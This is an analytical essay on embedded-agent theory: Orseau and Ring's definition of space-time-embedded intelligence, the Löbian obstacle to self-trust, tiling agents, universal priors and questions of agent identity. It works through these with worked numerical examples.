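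#### Trust in future probabilities

Other researchers have replaced proofs with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Its current estimate of a quantity eventually agrees with what it expects its later estimate to be, so it will not give a low estimate now while expecting to give a high one tomorrow. The program also satisfies a self-trust theorem. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 80%, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 80%. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the program can access those future probabilities only with limited precision, so it cannot tell whether one falls just above or just below 80%.

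This is trust in beliefs, but an agent that chooses a successor must also trust the successor's decisions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers another kind of estimator, which accepts heuristic arguments and can revise its conclusions later. If such an estimator learned that a good argument for a large value of X existed, it could raise its estimate of X without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, but the paper presents it only as plausible and does not prove it.

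#### Agents with no reason to change

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results on Vingean reflection by 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as aiming for an acceptable threshold. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

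Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on the result refuses to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

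Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on that behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

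Demski and colleagues' main theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows what rule it will use later, but not which actions it will choose. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, but only under strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the idea of Vingean reflection. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and apparently unreviewed manuscript, claims to replace this assumption with an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent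 learns.

The theorem gives an agent no reason to abandon its decision rule, whereas Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent that could approve improvements. The theorem also assumes a fair environment, where an agent's success does not depend on the details of how it thinks or on the processor it uses. A space-time-embedded agent's environment is not fair in this sense, since program B did better than A in the puzzle example only because it had a faster processor.

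### Whether the two papers conflict

Orseau and Ring define which initial program is best, while Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could justify its choice of a successor. The two papers are compatible because a program's value depends on what happens when the environment runs it, not on what the program can prove. Under the value equation, the procrastinating agent has value 0 because it never presses the button, and an agent that presses at once has a higher value.

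The best program may not need proofs. Suppose program L rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite safe, never finds such a proof because of the Löbian obstacle, and earns 0.5 per step. Program N tests each new version of itself on sample problems and installs the versions that do well. If N has a 90% chance of ending up with software that earns 0.9 per step and a 10% chance of ruining itself and earning nothing, its expected utility is about 0.81 per step. The 2012 definition ranks N above L, although neither program can prove that N's rewrites are safe.

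However, Orseau and Ring's claim to avoid self-reference "entirely" holds only for the definition. A person or machine within the environment still has to find a good program. Programmers have an easier first choice than the agent does. If they believe that ZFC proves only true statements, they can approve an agent that uses ZFC, much as T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. If they also want that agent to approve its own successors indefinitely, they must either use something like Fallenstein's infinite sequence or accept a risk of error like N's.

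Fallenstein and Soares's model leaves out part of what makes an agent space-time-embedded, because the current search for a proof takes no time and the environment never interrupts it. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to live, and finding a proof that removes all of N's risk takes 30 of them, during which the agent earns nothing. Even if it then earns 0.9 at each remaining step, its average over all 100 steps is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, compared with 0.81 for N. Orseau and Ring's equation accounts for the reward lost during those 30 steps, but the target theorem in the one-step model does not.

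## Whether the definition says enough to be a theory of intelligence

Orseau and Ring's equation accounts for the steps an agent loses to a long proof search because it covers anything an environment might do to the agent's memory. Wyeth and Hutter write that this general definition seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but that it makes so few assumptions that they "are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". They make the remark in passing, in a survey of related work. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might change. But he objects that because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes, it gives no way to compute the environment distribution, ρ.

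### Stones, inputs and outputs

Other critics told Orseau that the definition loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. It applies to any block of bits in an environment, even one that isn't on a computer. Orseau replied in his interview with MIRI that the ordinary framework also counts a stone as an agent, one whose policy ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value.

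This is a fair reply, since a measure of intelligence should be able to give a low score to something unintelligent. But a stone can also get the highest score. In the Game of Life example, the utility is 1 as long as the agent's heart keeps its pattern. Suppose a bare block of four cells survives in the 95% of possible surroundings where no glider ever reaches the heart, and dies at once in the rest. Its value is 0.95. Suppose also that a larger pattern can fend off every glider, but its machinery wrecks its own heart at the start in 10% of surroundings, so its value is 0.90. The bare block is then the optimal agent. Orseau and Ring expect that survival may require learning if the length limit is large enough, but this depends on ρ and the utility function, both of which the definition leaves open.

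Orseau later worked on how to tell an agent from a stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. Suppose an object on a grid is either a device that moves in one of four directions at random or an agent that moves towards a light 90% of the time, and the prior probability that it is an agent is 1%. If the object moves towards the light five times in a row, the odds in favour of an agent rise by a factor of (0.9/0.25)⁵, or about 605, and the probability becomes 86%. But an observer has to decide what counts as the object before recording its moves.

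In the interview, Orseau doubted that one can always do this. He asked how anyone can identify an AI as a single entity if it copies itself and splits into parts on many computers and robots. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, in which case the agent would have no well-defined input and output channels.

Orseau had also heard that the framework was too difficult to use. He answered that he and Ring wanted it to be closer to the real world, not to make theorems easy to prove, and that any difficulty came from the world itself. This explains why a realistic theory might be hard to use, but not why it should make so few assumptions. Lewandowski and colleagues also have the environment compute the agent, but they assumed a local rule and a fixed set of cells, which allowed them to prove their boundary theorem.

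### Who the agent is, where it ends and when it dies

Orseau and Ring see the lack of a fixed boundary as an opportunity to ask new questions: which part of the whole computation gives the agent its identity, where the agent stops and its environment starts, what would count as the agent's death, and which environments are most likely to have produced a given agent. The last question cannot be asked in the ordinary framework, where the agent is assumed to exist from the first step. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) similarly criticizes standard definitions of intelligence for starting with an agent already distinct from its environment, although intelligent agents do not appear ready-made.

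Orseau and Ring suggest the initial program π₁, the utility function u and the horizon function γ as possible sources of identity. These can give different answers about whether an agent still exists. Suppose a thermostat's software copies itself to a new chip in the hall, and somebody destroys the old chip. If the agent is whatever runs the program in π₁, it still exists in the hall. If it is the exact contents of π₁, it ended when the thermostat stored its first temperature reading. If u defines the agent, the answer depends on what u measures. A utility function that reads only the old chip gives 0 from then on, while the value of one that measures the warmth of the room may not change.

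Whether an agent counts as dead depends on a similar choice. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a utility of 1 only while its code is identical to the original, so installing a faster version of its software would kill it. The agent with a heart could replace everything except the heart and still be alive. The value equation works with either utility function, since it adds up utilities and doesn't require a separate test of whether the agent is alive.

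The definition therefore lets theorists state these questions precisely, which is all Orseau and Ring claim, but it does not answer them. Orseau returned to copies in *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014), a formal model for multiple AIs that can be copied.

### An environment that punishes one program

Orseau and Ring remark that once environments can read an agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all of them. "Asymptotically as good" means here that any shortfall in average reward shrinks to zero over time. The proof is short:

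1. Take any agent π, and let the environment read the agent's memory before the first step.
2. If the memory contains exactly π, the environment gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. Otherwise it gives a reward of 1 at every step.
3. After any number of steps, π has an average reward of 0 and every other agent has an average of 1. The gap never shrinks, so π is not asymptotically as good as the others.
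4. Since π could be any agent, no agent meets the standard.

The environment determines once whether to punish π and stores the result. If it checked the memory again at every step, π could escape the punishment by changing one bit of itself. The proof thus depends on treating the initial program as the agent's identity.

The result makes the choice of ρ unavoidable. Suppose π and π′ differ only in one bit that plays no part in any calculation. Let w be the probability of the environment that punishes π, and w′ the probability of the one that punishes π′. If the two programs earn the same amount, c, from all other environments together, then

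V(π) = w′ + c and V(π′) = w + c.

The useless bit decides which program is better, and it does so through the probabilities w and w′.

A universal prior usually makes this difference tiny. An environment that punishes π has to contain a description of π. If that description takes 900 bits and the rest of the environment takes 100, the environment's weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a theorist could choose a universal machine on which the same environment has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. On that machine, π has a value of at most 1/2 and π′ has a value of at least 1/2.

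#### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment can also react to what an agent would do, which gives the agent a reason to examine itself. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of Legg's measure for environments that can simulate the agent.

In one example from Alexander and colleagues, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives a reward of −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs for 100,000 steps, and their average rewards ranged from −0.24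 to −0.50.

In Alexander and colleagues' definition, an environment must treat two programs alike if they would act the same way in every possible situation, so it cannot penalize a program for containing a useless bit. But it can treat two agents differently because they would act differently in a situation that neither will ever reach. To show that this can change an agent's overall score, they use a universal machine that gives almost all the weight to one such environment. They call this machine unreasonable, but the definition does not rule it out.

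#### The same problem for AIXI

The choice of universal machine matters even when the environment cannot read the agent's code. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They conclude that scores on Legg's measure are entirely subjective. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

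Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence of bits by at most a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the correct answer after every guess, but an agent with a bad prior may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. One remedy is to allow only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

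An AIXI-like agent also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, so Wyeth and Hutter's objection applies partly to the theory they work in. The embedded definition makes this dependence worse, because the environment also determines what the agent's program means.

### What the designers have to know

Hibbard's own agents learn a model of their environment from their past actions and observations. He finds no equivalent step in the 2012 definition, which has no observations, and concludes that the definition cannot be the basis of a solution.

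The list of past memory contents could serve as evidence instead, since a universal prior can predict the next item on that list just as it predicts observations. But the list is empty when the designers choose π₁, and without other knowledge they cannot tell what a program will do. Suppose the agent's memory is one bit long. On chip A, a 1 switches on a heater and a 0 does nothing, while chip B does the reverse. The utility is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. If the two chips are equally probable, the programs 1 and 0 both have a value of 1/2. If the designers know enough about the chip to be 99% sure that it is chip A, program 1 has a value of 0.99 and program 0 has a value of 0.01.

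Orseau and Ring's advice to adjust a universal prior with everything people know is more important than it looks. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objects that the designers have to supply a ρ that already describes their beliefs, so the definition tells us little about how an embedded agent should learn. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The only fact about our universe they mention is that it lets intelligent agents persist through large stretches of space and time, partly thanks to protective skulls.

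### Leuenberger: a prior for a present mind

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) tries to specify ρ with as little extra knowledge as possible. He takes a human as the agent and replaces the policy with a mind-state, an encoding of the whole brain's state. The mind-state includes the person's present pleasure and suffering, so utility depends on one mind-state at a time. The only knowledge he adds to the universal prior is the agent's present mind-state, a, which he argues already contains everything the agent knows.

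The calculation assumes that a universal machine with a random program outputs a sequence of mind-states, σ. The agent knows that a is somewhere in the sequence but not at which position, N. Leuenberger gives simpler position numbers a higher probability and sets

ρ(x) = P(σ = x | σ_N = a).

For example, suppose there are only two possible sequences, X = (a, b, b) with a probability of 2/3 and Y = (c, a, d) with 1/3. The three positions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent can be in X only at position 1, which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and in Y only at position 2, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. X is therefore four times as probable as Y. (One line of Leuenberger's derivation omits the evidence that a provides about position and would make X only twice as probable, but his later lines include it.)

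He then writes the value of being in mind-state a as

V(a) = Σ w(b | a) u(b),

where the sum runs over all mind-states b. The weight w(b | a) is the expected total of the horizon weights at the positions where b occurs, and measures how much the agent should care about b's utility while it is in a. He derives that this weight is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(b | a)), where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a.

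This makes identity a matter of degree. To decide whether a traveller survives teleportation, Leuenberger compares the weight of the traveller's later mind-state with the weight it would have if the traveller had stayed at home. A ratio near 1 makes teleportation acceptable, and a ratio near 0 makes it equivalent to suicide. Suppose getting from the earlier mind-state to the later one takes a 1,000-bit program if the traveller stays at home. If it takes 1,001 bits after teleportation, the ratio is 1/2, and if it takes 1,010 bits, the ratio is about 1/1,000.

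Nothing restricts b to the agent's own future, so the same formula also sets how much weight to give another person's utility. Leuenberger hopes to use it to settle whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational.

A change of universal machine could easily produce a difference of ten bits, so the same journey might be harmless under one machine and fatal under another. Leuenberger suggests that researchers should agree on one mechanism, preferably one suited to network-like structures such as brains. He concedes that nobody can yet calculate the numbers, and calls finding efficient approximations the grand challenge.

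His ρ suits a mind that already exists better than it suits the designers' choice of a first program. Suppose the designers compare two initial memories for a thermostat, identical except that one contains a forged record of a month at 21°. The forged record makes a warm room more probable given that memory alone, so it raises V. The designers know the room is cold, but this ρ uses only what is in the thermostat's memory.

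### Soares: a score for agents inside their universe

Soares looks for an embedded counterpart to Legg's measure. He lists what a formula for it would need: a set of environments, a way to score an agent in each, and a distribution over the environments. He does not give a finished formula.

Almost no Turing machine contains a given agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them. Soares considers using only the machines that embed the agent's algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". The set of machines would also differ from one algorithm to another, which could distort comparisons. Suppose algorithm A can run in two environments and earns 0.9 in each. Algorithm B earns 0.95 in each of those two, but it can also run in a third, where it earns 0.1. If all environments have equal weight, B averages 0.67 and A averages 0.9, even though B does better wherever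 both can run.

The score must also reflect what the agent achieves, not only what it observes. Soares imagines an agent built to create diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To score it, someone has to find those atoms in the environment's representation, which may be based on unfamiliar physics. Orseau and Ring's utility function has the same difficulty if it covers the whole environment. Live cells are easy to count in the Game of Life, but nobody knows a general rule for finding a warm room on the tape of an arbitrary Turing machine.

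The distribution should favour simple worlds, but it also has to include the real one, whose physics may surprise us. An agent cannot meet both requirements by considering only worlds small enough to simulate. Soares describes a predictor that tests every environment program up to a certain length, provided the program needs at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that computes the predictor must also take more than t steps. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

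A reader of So8res's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), the forum post about the report, asked in the comments why the agent's observations could not encode its place in the environment. In the Heating Up game, for example, a sensor could report the heat from the agent's hardware. This would help the agent, but it would not fix Legg's measure, in which the environment receives only the agent's actions. Two agents that took the same actions would therefore have to produce the same heat, even if one had calculated a thousand times as much.

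Orseau and Ring's definition avoids some of these problems because it requires less. It needs no test for whether an environment embeds an algorithm, since it applies to any environment with room for the initial bits. It also doesn't need to define what a deterministic agent "could have done", which Soares considers an open problem, because it compares different initial programs, and the designers really can choose between those. But it leaves open the choice of u and ρ, which contain most of what Soares wants to explain.

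### What a useful result would look like

The definition has already helped state a problem. Fallenstein and Soares used it to show that a self-improving agent choosing its next version faces the same maximisation problem as its original programmers. A stronger defence would be a theorem describing the best embedded agent in a case where the ordinary framework gives the wrong answer.

A short calculation shows where not to look for such a case. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the environment interferes with its program, memory or speed with a probability of at most ε per step. Without interference, the agent behaves exactly as it would on a separate machine. The probability of any interference by step t is at most tε, and utility is never above 1, so the expected utilities in the two models differ by at most tε at that step. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total difference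 is at most

(1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) ε = 2ε.

The best program for the separate machine is therefore within 4ε of the best embedded program. If ε is one in a thousand, the loss from choosing the wrong framework is at most 0.004. This supports Orseau's concession that the ordinary framework is quite safe inside an unbreakable skull. The bound is no reassurance if the agent can alter its own machine, as program B did in the puzzle example.

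The Game of Life would be a good place to look for the theorem. A theorist would first fix a distribution ρ over the cells outside the agent's square, then prove that no pattern has a value above, say, 0.6 if it returns to the same state after every glider it survives, as a ring of eaters does. Such a pattern learns nothing from an attack. If the theorist could then construct a pattern of the same size that keeps a trace of past gliders, uses it to prepare for later ones and reaches 0.7, the best agent in that world would have to learn. The result would be more convincing if it held for a wide range of distributions and not just a convenient ρ. If patterns that learn nothing were nearly optimal under all of those distributions, Wyeth and Hutter's doubt would look justified.
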